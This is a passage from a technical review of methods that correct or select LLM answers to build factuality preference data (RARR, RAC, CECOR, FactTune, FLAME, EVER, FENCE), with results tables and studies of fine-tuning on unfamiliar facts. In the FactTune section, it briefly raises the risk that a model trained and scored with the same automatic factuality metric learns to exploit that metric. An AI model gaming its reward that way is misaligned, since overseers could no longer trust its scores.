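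EFEC was trained on single sentences, which probably explains why it shortened longer texts, and LaMDA's developers had not optimized it for preservation. Gao and colleagues therefore don't present the comparison as proof that RARR is the best method. LaMDA also searched for its own evidence, while EFEC used the evidence RARR had retrieved.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, compares only the two editors that used the same evidence. On the search queries, EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points and kept the intent of 16% of the texts, while RARR raised it by 8.0 points and kept the intent of 90%. Huang took these figures from Gao and colleagues rather than running a new test, but because both editors used the same evidence, better search can't explain the difference. Huang concludes that evaluations should report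 both the newly supported claims and how much of the original's supported content survived.

RARR leads in the combined score in large part because it changes little of the original answers. Leaving the search-query answers unedited would give an attribution of 35.4 and a preservation of 100, for a combined score of 52.3, which is far above both earlier editors and not much below RARR's 57.0. The conversations are better evidence that RARR's edits help, because unedited answers would score only 23.3 there, against RARR's 41.5.

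Most sentences remained unsupported after RARR's edits. The researchers edited 30 of the search-query answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, and the edited answers still had a preservation score of 88%. Small edits could therefore have fixed much more than RARR did. RARR also struggled with other kinds of text. On news summaries, the automatic attribution score fell from 18.3 to 16.9, and searches could return results about a different person with the same name. On explanations for ELI5 questions, the score rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. Many of those answers contain opinions, and an answer with a false premise may need more rewriting than RARR's limit allows.

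### When to leave a claim alone: RAC

In one test, Gao and colleagues removed the verifier, so the reviser edited the text after every search. Preservation fell in all three sets, while automatic attribution fell in two and rose slightly in the third. In one example, the text said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a page saying that ships' ballast water is a major route for non-native marine species, and the reviser replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water", although the page did not mention this starfish.

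Language models seem prone to such unnecessary changes. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing, reports that models made the most false corrections per text on texts that contained no errors. They often changed style or wording even when explicitly told not to.

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *RAC*, tested when it helps to check claims before correcting them. Their system searches once per prompt and splits the answer into claims. In the version with a verifier, it labels each claim supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and corrects only the contradicted ones. It keeps claims that the evidence doesn't mention, because deleting them gave worse results in early trials. The model then rewrites the whole answer using the resulting list of claims.

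The table shows FActScores, as percentages, for biographies by Llama 2 7B Chat, which also did its own verifying and revising.

| | Written from memory | Written with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| Correct every claim | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Verify first, then correct contradicted claims | 50.4 | 90.7 |

Verifying claims first lost nearly all the benefit of correction when about half the claims lacked support, apparently because the verifier missed too many errors. But correcting every claim did more harm than good when nine in ten were already supported. A stronger verifier narrows the gap between the two methods. When GPT-3.5 Turbo checked and corrected biographies that Llama had written from memory, verifying first scored 70.1 and correcting everything scored 77.2. Li and Flanigan therefore use the verifier only for answers written with retrieved documents.

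They also ran RARR on biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same model and documents as for their own system, RAC. RARR raised the score from 78.9 to 79.6 for biographies written without documents, but lowered it from 93.4 to 85.5 for those written with them. RAC reached 88.2 and 93.7. RAC took about four times as long as writing the answer, and RARR took 70 times as long. EVER scored 93.3 on the biographies written without documents but was even slower than RARR.

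Replacing the search results with the reference documents for each biography raised RAC's score for biographies written from memory only from 88.2 to 88.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97.6 when it wrote the biographies directly from those documents. Much of RAC's remaining error therefore came from its correction and rewriting.

### Training the reviser: CECOR

RARR and RAC prompt general-purpose models to make corrections. In *CECOR*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model to make them. This model corrects single claims that depend on several facts, such as a claim about which of two writers had the wider range of professions. Few datasets pair such claims with their corrections, so the researchers create false claims from true ones.

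A model breaks a correct claim into reasoning steps. It then changes one step, for instance by swapping a name or negating a statement, and turns the steps back into a fluent claim. Filters keep the new claim only if it contradicts the evidence, reads well, and still needs more than one step of reasoning. The small model learns to turn the false claim back into the true one.

In a second stage, the small model practises on false claims from fact-checking collections and learns by reinforcement. Its reward for turning a claim c into c′, given evidence E, is a sum of three scores:

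$$R(c, c') = S_{\text{correct}}(c', E) + S_{\text{similar}}(c, c') + S_{\text{fluent}}(c')$$

The first two terms play roughly the same part as attribution and preservation. GPT-4o mini provided the reward.

The tests confirm that overlap measures can be misleading. On HOVER, a collection of multi-step claims, a reviser that returned every claim unchanged scored 63.0 on SARI, which rewards keeping, adding and deleting the right words. That was higher than the 58.6 scored by GPT-4o mini with eight examples, but language models acting as judges gave the unchanged claims only 0.03 to 0.09 out of 1.

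CECOR's second stage raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HOVER from 0.45 to 0.83 with GPT-4o mini as judge, from 0.59 to 0.80 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.68 to 0.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain was largest with GPT-4o mini, which had also supplied the reward, so the scores from the other two judges are more reliable. GPT-4o mini itself, with no examples or extra training, scored at least as high as the trained model with both of those judges. CECOR therefore brought a small model close to GPT-4o mini's performance.

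Zhu and colleagues also used their own error-injection method to make the false HOVER claims for the test, so the first stage had prepared the model for this kind of error. In most tests, they gave the model the right evidence. When a 1-billion-parameter version used retrieved paragraphs instead, the score GPT-4o mini gave it on HOVER fell from 0.62 to 0.45.

Including similarity in the reward did not guarantee small edits. On a set of simpler claims with human-made corrections, the second stage's training on judged correctness raised GPT-4o mini's rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.49 to 0.94. It also moved the model's edits away from the human ones, lowering SARI from 72.7 to 55.8, though some of that drop may come from valid corrections that were worded differently.

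### How a bad rewrite affects a preference pair

A reviser can miss an error, make a correct claim wrong, change the meaning of the text, or delete a claim it could have corrected. In each case, the revised version is still the chosen answer in the pair.

Missing an error usually does the least damage. If both texts contain the same false date, training on the pair does little to make the model more or less likely to produce it. In DPO, the words before the first edit cancel exactly because the policy assigns them the same probability in both texts. Shared words after the edit cancel only approximately because they follow different text. If the reviser changes nothing, there is no pair to train on.

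Missed errors, however, limit what a reward model can learn from the pairs. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that a model checking its own answer may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake, and that a single search channel can return incomplete evidence. In RARR's main tests, PaLM checked and revised two sets of texts that it had written itself.

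A partial correction is worse than none because it can make an answer contradict itself. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, a model answered that he has five fingers and so needs only one. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand. Training a reward model to prefer the edited answer over the original would train it to score a contradictory answer higher.

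When RARR changes a correct claim to a false one, the resulting pair labels the false version as better. One text correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a web page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, which shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. Such a pair does the most harm to a reward model that already scores the correct text higher. If the model scores the NBC text 2 points above the MeTV text, the training loss pushes it towards the false version at 88% of full strength, compared with 50% for a model that scores the two equally.

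A single figure for overall improvement can hide such cases. Huang defines a repair rate, the share of wrong answers that an intervention corrects, and a harm rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Huang proposes these rates for edits to a model's internal states, but they also work for rewriting. Suppose a set of answers contains 400 true claims and 100 false ones. One reviser corrects 60 false claims and makes 20 true ones false, while another corrects 42 and makes 2 false. Both produce a net gain of 40 true claims, but a quarter of the first reviser's changes would train a reward model to prefer a false claim, compared with one in 22 of the second's.

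When a rewrite changes the meaning, the two texts differ in too many ways at once. A reward model trained on EFEC's version of the pay commission text could learn to prefer supported claims, but it could just as easily learn to prefer short answers. Revisers can also leave traces of their instructions. When RAC corrected a biography of the actress Sara Paxton claim by claim, it wrote that she had not released a debut album and that her animal welfare work was "not mentioned in the passage". A policy trained on such texts might start denying things nobody had asked about.

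If many pairs correct errors by deleting them, a reward model can learn to favour answers with fewer details. Another biography of Paxton gave her date of birth as November 25, 1988. RAC's verifier marked this as false, but RAC's final text gave no date, even though RARR's version of her biography had April 25. A pair made from RAC's two texts could discourage the November date without teaching the April one.

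Preservation scores and limits on edit size can filter out many of the pairs whose meaning changed. They would not catch the MeTV mistake, which changed only four characters. Checking the revised text against the same web page would not catch it either, because the mistake came from that page.

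## Choosing the better sample or rewriting it: FactTune and EVER

A developer can avoid bad rewrites by choosing among the model's own answers instead. If a model writes ten biographies of the same person, some will usually contain fewer errors than others, and an automatic check can identify them. Tian and colleagues built FactTune's preference pairs this way in November 2023. In the same month, Kang and colleagues released EVER, which corrects an answer while the model is still writing it and treats the corrected text as the better one. Both groups trained the policy with DPO, without a separate reward model. They used small Llama models, so their scores reflect the technology of 2023.

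### FactTune: ranking samples by their claims

Tian and colleagues call their method factuality tuning, or FactTune. A model writes several answers to each prompt, choosing words partly at random so that the answers differ. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for fact-checking, judges whether Wikipedia supports them. The answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims judged to be supported.

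The researchers then pair every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. The number of pairs from n answers is

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so ten answers give 45 pairs, minus any ties. The best of the ten is the chosen text in nine pairs, the worst is the rejected text in nine, and those in between appear on both sides. Ten biographies of each of 288 people made up to 12,960 training pairs. A second set contained questions about 150 medical conditions, such as the common symptoms of a stroke. With six questions per condition and six answers per question, it made up to 13,500 pairs.

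Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the answers, good and bad, so that it was already likely to produce texts like those in the pairs. Llama-1 7B generated the answers for both datasets, so the pairs were not strictly on-policy when the researchers trained Llama-2 on them, although both texts in a pair still came from the same model.

### Ranking by the model's own confidence

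Many subjects have no good reference text, so Tian and colleagues also tried ranking answers without one. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score depends on how much those answers agree.

Suppose the question is when Karen Lindholt was born, and 14 answers say 1871 while six say 1881. The maximum confidence is the share of the most common answer, 0.7. The expected confidence is the sum of the squared shares:

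$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

This is the chance that an answer picked at random from the model's answers is correct, assuming each distinct answer's chance of being correct equals its share of the total. The questions have to be precise. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and the ambiguity of the question would then look like uncertainty about his instrument.

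Neither score depends on which answer the biography contains. A biography with 1871 and one with 1881 should score about the same, since both lead to the same question. The method can therefore teach a model to leave out claims it is unsure about, but not which of two dates is right.

### Results, including the comparison with RLHF

The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2 7B, and the resulting precision. Llama-2-Chat is the version that Meta trained with RLHF.

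| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong | Precision | Medical: correct / wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all answers | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| FactTune, expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then FactTune with Wikipedia | 20.0 / 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 66.7% |

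Compared with fine-tuning alone, ranking against Wikipedia reduced errors and increased the number of correct claims, so the model did not become more precise just by saying less. Ranking by confidence somewhat reduced the number of correct claims in the biographies. The drop was larger with Llama-1, where ranking by maximum confidence gave slightly higher precision than ranking against Wikipedia (81.9% versus 81.2%) but fewer correct claims per biography (9.7 versus 14.5).

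The paper's abstract reports error rates 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. The medical figure matches the results, but the biography figure should be 47%, because errors fell from 22.6% of claims to 12.0%. The 53% is the proportion of errors that remained.

This comparison also favours FactTune, because Meta trained Llama-2-Chat to handle requests of every kind, while Tian and colleagues trained their models on the two tasks they tested. The last row of the table is a better test of whether the method adds anything to RLHF, because it shows the results of applying it to Llama-2-Chat itself. The error rate fell by 21% for biographies and 13% for medical questions. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. Training Llama-2-Chat on medical pairs brought its precision on biographies to 79.6%, and training it on biographies raised its precision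 on medical questions to 63.5%.

The same kind of score picked the training answers and measured the results, so the model could have learned to exploit it. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check 25 answers per model against Wikipedia. For Llama-1's biographies, the checkers measured a rise from 58.2% to 84.6%, about as large as the automatic one. On medical questions, they measured a rise of 17.6 points, compared with 27.2 for the automatic score. The improvement is probably real, but the automatic score may exaggerate it outside biographies.

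The writing got somewhat worse. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-ranked model's answers more fluent than the fine-tuned model's in only 33 of 100 comparisons, whereas the expected-confidence model won 80. In the first version of the paper, Tian and colleagues describe the tuned models' sentences as simpler and less conversational, and mention biographies with accurate facts in an unnatural order. A sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig names the same two films twice and says she was nominated for a Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

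### FLAME: keeping factuality apart from helpfulness

FactTune's pairs don't reflect whether an answer is useful. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to general instructions, where a model must also be helpful and many requests don't call for facts.

They first showed that ordinary training can increase errors. Llama-2 70B, given five example biographies and no further training, had a FActScore of 53.1. Fine-tuning it on answers written by people lowered the score to 44.7, and DPO on pairs ranked for instruction-following lowered it further, to 42.3. The answers also became longer, and the number of wrong claims per biography rose from 13.5 to 35.0.

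FLAME changes both stages. The model first sorts instructions into those that need factual knowledge, such as a request for a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns from people's answers to non-factual instructions and from its own answers to factual ones, so that it isn't trained to state things it doesn't know.

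In the DPO stage, the model writes four answers to each new instruction and rates them from 1 to 5 for how well they follow it. The best and worst form an ordinary preference pair. If the instruction is factual, a separate checker computes the share of claims that Wikipedia passages support, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares form a second pair. Lin and colleagues discard this second pair if

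$$|r_{\text{IF}}(y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_{\text{IF}}(y_{\text{rejected}})| > 0.5$$

where r_IF is the instruction-following rating. This prevents a factual pair from rewarding an answer that is much less helpful, and also removes pairs in which the more factual answer is much more helpful. The remaining pairs differ mainly in accuracy.

Lin and colleagues call the checker a factuality reward model, but they did not train it on preference pairs. It uses one model to extract claims and another to verify them, and it is used only to choose pairs for DPO. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human annotations.

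The table compares versions of Llama-2 70B on biographies. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a version's answers to the standard model's on 805 general instructions, so 50% is a tie.

| Fine-tuning stage | Pairs used in DPO | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers (standard) | Instruction-following | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
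| People's answers | Factuality | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| People's answers | Both | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Mixed answers | Instruction-following | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
| Mixed answers (FLAME) | Both | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Using factual pairs alone made the model more accurate but less helpful, while the full method improved accuracy with no apparent loss of helpfulness. A later reproduction, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, confirmed that accuracy improved but did not confirm that helpfulness was unaffected.

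On biographies, FLAME gained 5.6 points, most of them from the fine-tuning stage and 1.6 from adding the factual pairs afterward. The pairs added more on two sets of broader factual instructions, 4.8 and 3.9 points. But the finished model made about twice as many false claims per biography as the original model did when given five examples.

Keeping the two ratings separate made little difference in itself. Lin and colleagues also tried choosing pairs by a weighted sum of the two, with factuality counting five times as much. The sum gave nearly twice as many factual pairs, with a FActScore of 45.1 and a preference rate of 50.1%, compared with 44.9 and 51.7% for separate ratings.

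### EVER: correcting each sentence before writing the next

EVER stands for "real-time verification and rectification". Kang and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence describing Shin Jea-hwan as an artistic gymnast who was born on November 2, 1998, and raised by travelling circus performers.

1. The model writes one sentence, either from memory or with retrieved documents in its prompt.
2. It lists the details that could be wrong, in this case the occupation, the date and the circus family.
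3. It turns each detail into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
4. Acting as the verifier, it labels each detail supported, contradicted or not mentioned, after writing out its reasoning. It works from search results or, in a version without retrieval, from its own memory.
5. If any detail is not supported, the model revises the sentence and checks it again. It then writes the next sentence.

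If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model replaces it with the correct one. If the evidence does not mention a detail, the model rewrites the entire sentence, using the evidence and a note on what was wrong. If a sentence in a biography still contains an unmentioned detail after the second check, EVER marks it "not sure". For short factual questions, EVER declines to answer if it has no other verified answer.

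One round of revision is usually enough. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, biographies scored 94.5 after one round, 95.2 after three and 93.8 after four.

The "not mentioned" label covers several problems. Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 details that EVER had labelled this way. In 65% of cases, the evidence lacked the information. In another 15%, the evidence was relevant but the answer required an inference, and 9% were matters of opinion, such as whether a footballer had left a lasting impact. The other 11% were mistakes, because the evidence supported or contradicted the detail.

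EVER corrects each sentence before the model writes the next because early errors can lead to later ones, an effect known as snowballing. A model writes each sentence to follow from the text so far. If the Lindholt biography opens with 1871 as her year of birth, a later sentence may say that she began teaching at 25, in 1896. A reviser that sees only the finished text then has to find and correct both dates. If EVER changes 1871 to 1881 immediately, the model writes the next sentence to follow from the corrected year.

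The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, EVER gave the exact answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the chain of reasoning after it is complete. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to snowballing, but EVER used the dataset's own documents as evidence, while CRITIC used Google. A cleaner test would use the same verifier, reviser and evidence, and vary only the timing of the corrections.

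### EVER against RARR

Kang and colleagues also ran RARR on their own models, using the same kind of Google search. Each model wrote its biographies from memory, and the scores are FActScores.

| Model | No correction | RARR | EVER with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 36.8 | 37.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.3 | 41.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 74.3 | 94.5 |

Much of this gap probably comes from claims that the evidence does not mention, which FActScore counts as errors and RARR mostly leaves in place. The original RARR also used PaLM, a far larger model than either Llama model here. RARR's weakness was clearest in biographies of little-known people, where it failed to reduce errors, while EVER's precision was about the same for famous and obscure subjects.

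The comparison leaves out preservation, so it does not show how much of each first draft survived EVER's rewriting.

Using GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kang and colleagues measured 142 seconds per biography for EVER and 211 for RARR. Li and Flanigan later found that RARR was faster.

### Training on EVER's texts

Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs in which the chosen texts were biographies produced by EVER. They then used FActScore's 183 people to test whether training on corrected texts improved the model when it wrote without a verifier or documents.

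The paper describes the method as pairing a corrected answer with the uncorrected one, but in the experiment the rejected texts were 20 other biographies of the same person, sampled at random from the model. The two texts in a pair could therefore differ in length, order and choice of facts as well as in accuracy.

Kang and colleagues also tested alternatives: FactTune and a simpler baseline in which the chosen texts were biographies written with retrieved documents but never checked or revised. The middle column shows how Llama 2 7B Chat scored in their earlier tests when it wrote each kind of text directly, and the last column shows the score after training.

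| Chosen texts | FActScore of such texts | FActScore of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | 36.8 |
| Higher-scoring samples (FactTune) | – | 45.4 |
| Rewritten from the model's own knowledge | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Written with documents, not revised | 79.4 | 50.2 |
| Written from memory, then revised against evidence | 76.9 | 52.8 |
| Written with documents, then revised against evidence | 86.4 | 53.9 |

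The best version of EVER gained 17.1 points over the untuned model, while the baseline without verification or revision gained 13.4. Checking and rewriting the texts therefore added at most 3.7 points, and the paper reports no margin of error or repeated training runs to help judge a difference of that size. The experiment is good evidence for training on better-informed texts, but much weaker evidence for the rewriting step.

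Better training texts also brought sharply diminishing returns. The best chosen texts scored 86.4, about 40 points above those rewritten from the model's own knowledge, but the model trained on them scored only 6.6 points higher. Correcting facts about one person does little to help the model write about another, so the model probably learns a habit, such as leaving out details it is unsure of. Kang and colleagues report the score but not the number of claims, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from making fewer claims.

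Revision may have an advantage, based on one comparison in the table. Biographies written from memory and then revised were slightly less accurate than those written with documents (76.9 against 79.4), but training on the revised biographies gave a slightly better model (52.8 against 50.2). Revised drafts may keep more of what the model would have written on its own, which would make them easier to learn from. The difference is small, though, and the experiment was not designed to test this.

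### Why the same kind of pair failed in FLAME

Lin and colleagues tried nearly the same baseline in a pilot study and got the opposite result. The chosen texts were biographies that Llama-2 7B had written with retrieved documents, and the rejected texts were biographies it had written without them. DPO on these pairs lowered the model's FActScore from 39.1 to 23.5 and raised the average number of wrong claims per biography from 22.0 to 34.9. DPO on pairs made by ranking the model's own biographies by FActScore, as in FactTune, raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6.

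Their explanation is that the documents contained facts the model did not know, so training it to write those facts taught it to supply similar details whether or not it knew them. If this were the whole explanation, Kang and colleagues' baseline should have failed too.

Other differences may account for the conflict. Kang and colleagues started from a chat model, while Lin and colleagues started from one without chat training and first fine-tuned it on the document-based biographies, which already lowered its score to 35.7. The chosen texts also differed in quality. Biographies written with documents scored 55.4 in Lin and colleagues' study and 79.4 in Kang and colleagues' study. The two groups used different versions of FActScore, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Lin and colleagues' chosen texts contained many more errors. Neither group tested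 which difference mattered.

### Selection compared with rewriting

Selection can reward a correct fact only if the model produces it. Suppose a model gives Lindholt's correct year of birth in 5% of its biographies. The chance that at least one of ten samples contains it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

so for most such facts, no pair would favour the right date. A reviser with the right document can put the date into the chosen text every time.

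Selection also ranks whole answers, so the preferred answer can still contain errors. One biography might get four of five claims right but give the wrong year of birth, while another gives the right year but makes two other errors. FactTune would prefer the first, and DPO on that pair would make the wrong year more likely and the right year less likely. Other pairs may offset this, since correct dates should appear more often in the better answers. Rewriting avoids the problem if the reviser finds the error.

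FactTune has the advantage of scoring both texts before ranking them, whereas EVER automatically prefers its own text. This is risky when EVER works from the model's own knowledge. Its texts averaged 46.7 in that setting, compared with 36.8 for ordinary samples, so with 20 samples per person, some of the rejected biographies were probably more accurate than the chosen one.

Selection also gives the policy less to learn besides accuracy, because the same model wrote both texts in the same way. It can still have side effects, such as the drop in fluency, but EVER's texts can also teach the policy to add "not sure" warnings if these stay in the training data.

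It is unclear which method is better, because each scored higher in one comparison. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, rewriting from the model's own knowledge beat FactTune by 1.9 points, even though FactTune had used reference documents to rank its samples. Rewriting with evidence beat it by 7.4 to 8.5 points. When Xie and colleagues later compared the two methods on the same Llama-2 chat model, FactTune scored higher, 46.6 to 42.7. In that comparison, the untrained model was the verifier for both methods, so EVER's rewrites depended on the judgement of the model that had made the errors.

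## Correcting only what the model already knows: FENCE

Lin and colleagues blamed the failure of their pairs on chosen texts containing facts the model had not learned. The same problem can arise with any method that corrects answers from documents. If the model has not learned Karen Lindholt's birth year and a reviser changes 1871 to 1881, training on the pair may teach the model to give birth years for other obscure botanists, whether or not it has learned them.

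Xie and colleagues designed FENCE to address this risk. When their system finds a false claim, it first tests whether the policy has any relevant knowledge. It corrects the claim if the policy seems to have some, and deletes it otherwise.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the objection on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first established what the model knew by asking each question with ten prompts, each containing different worked examples. From each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if no answer was right (36% of the questions), weakly known if right answers appeared only among the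 random samples, maybe known if some but not all of the ten most likely answers were right, and highly known if all ten were.

They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on new questions from all four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training facts | All questions, training stopped early | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
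|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered such questions reliably before and all the training answers were true.

The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. When training stopped early, it had learned most of the known facts in a mixed training set and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a fitted line:

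$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. Once learned, each tenth of the training set therefore raises accuracy by about 0.7 points if it consists of known facts and lowers it by about 0.8 points if it consists of unknown ones. Accuracy also fell, though less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

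These categories complicate the main argument for rewriting, that a reviser can supply facts the policy rarely gets right. Such facts are probably weakly known, and long training on weakly known facts also did harm, though much less than training on unknown ones. Training on facts the model sometimes got right was the most useful.

Training on a fact can harm accuracy even if the model has seen the fact before. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) compared two sets of training questions with the same answers. The answer was "USA" for every question about countries, "soccer" for sports and "actor" for occupations. One set covered famous subjects such as Chrysler and the actress Vanessa Angel, and the other covered little-known companies and people. The test used only questions with other answers, so repeating the three training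 answers could not help. The model trained on famous subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for the model trained on obscure ones.

Their explanation is that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation in two ways. It can use what it has stored about the name, or it can ignore the name and give a typical occupation. In a simplified model with one layer, they showed that each training example shifts attention, the weight the model gives to each word, according to

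$$\text{change in attention to the name} \;\propto\; s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$$

where s_rel measures how much the stored information about the name helps to predict the right answer, and p_rel measures how much the type of question helps. For an obscure person, s_rel is small and the difference is often negative. Training then moves attention away from names in all questions of that type, including those about famous people. In Llama 7B, the researchers did find less attention to names after training on obscure subjects.

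Training on famous subjects shifts attention in the opposite direction. Training on a random half of the data, which mixed famous and obscure subjects, worked almost as well as training on the half with the most popular subjects. The objection should therefore be weaker for rewritten biographies, where a few unfamiliar corrections appear among many claims that the policy had already learned.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from EVER's, examines how a model responds when it has no answer. The paper proposes that during training the model learns the response that does least badly across all the unfamiliar examples, and then gives that response to new unfamiliar questions. In one multiple-choice test, the answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers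 to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. After training, Llama 2 7B moved towards an even split between B and C on unfamiliar test questions.

The fallback can also be a refusal. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity had no such effect. In reinforcement learning, the fallback depended on the price of refusing. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options is worth

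$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

on average. If refusing also cost 3 points, the model guessed. If refusing cost nothing, it refused. Applied to rewritten biographies, this suggests that a policy will invent dates for strangers if its training texts give dates it could not have known, and will leave them out if the texts do.

### How far the objection reaches

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it smaller in some settings. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that training LLaMA-7B on known facts worked best and training it on unknown facts worst. In *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025), Gong, Huang and Liang trained Llama-3.1-8B on either known or unknown facts, and it scored 40.3% and 28.3% respectively on short questions of the same kind. The gap shrank to less than a point on a general test with a different format,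 and from 12 points to 2 when they improved the prompt at test time, for instance with worked examples.

If a better prompt recovers most of the lost answers, much of the knowledge must still be in the model. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' account, in which the model has stopped using that knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead describes the harm as forgetting.

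Gong and colleagues measured a FActScore of 58.3 on biographies, the kind of text FENCE rewrites, after training on known subjects, and 55.5 after training on unknown ones. Keeping unfamiliar facts out of biographies may therefore raise the score by only a few points.

Most of this evidence comes from imitation training on short answers. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and did not test DPO or longer texts. Lin and colleagues' failed pairs are still the closest test of the objection for preference training, but their chosen texts differed from the rejected ones in more than familiarity.

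### Training the verifier to write critiques

Strictly, FENCE is the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Xie and colleagues trained it on public datasets in which people had judged whether documents supported statements in summaries, answers and dialogues. Most of these statements were labelled only as factual or not, which gives a reviser little information for correcting them, so the researchers added explanations, called critiques.

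The larger Llama 3 70B judged each statement ten times, writing a critique and a label each time. If one of the labels matched the human judgement, the researchers kept its critique. If none matched, they discarded the example. They reasoned that a critique leading to the right label is probably right itself. A manual check of 45 critiques found 43 accurate.

The researchers also added documents from three tools: Bing search, a copy of Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people and things. For example, one dataset contained the false claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was born in November 1977, along with a Wikipedia article to check it against. The tools returned other pages that gave his birth year as 1976, in formats ranging from a long article to a list of facts. The researchers kept new documents only if Llama 3 70B used them to reach the same verdict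 as the human annotators.

FENCE was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking datasets. The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported statements and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50. Before this training, Llama 3 8B scored 66.4. Training on the human labels alone raised the score to 71.8, adding critiques raised it to 73.7, and adding the extra documents raised it to 74.7. GPT-4, a much larger model of the time, scored 75.3. FENCE was about as accurate as GPT-4, but it still misjudged roughly one statement in four.

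### Correcting or deleting: Ted Thompson

Xie and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with a biography of Ted Thompson. The policy's opening passage describes him as an American football coach in the NFL, born on April 17, 1953. Llama 3 70B splits the passage into claims, the three tools fetch documents, and FENCE judges each claim against them. It labels the coaching claim "not mentioned" because the documents describe Thompson as a player and executive. It labels the birth date "contradicted" because the documents give January 17.

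The system then prompts the policy with each false claim and the question "Is this claim factual?", without any documents. The policy can answer true, false or unknown, and the system deletes the claim only if the answer is "unknown". In the example, the policy gives one of the other two answers for the occupation, so the system corrects it to "football player and executive". The policy answers "unknown" for the date, so the system deletes it, even though the documents contain the right one.

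The evidence therefore determines whether a claim has to change, and the policy's answer determines how it changes. EVER would always replace a contradicted date with the date in the documents.

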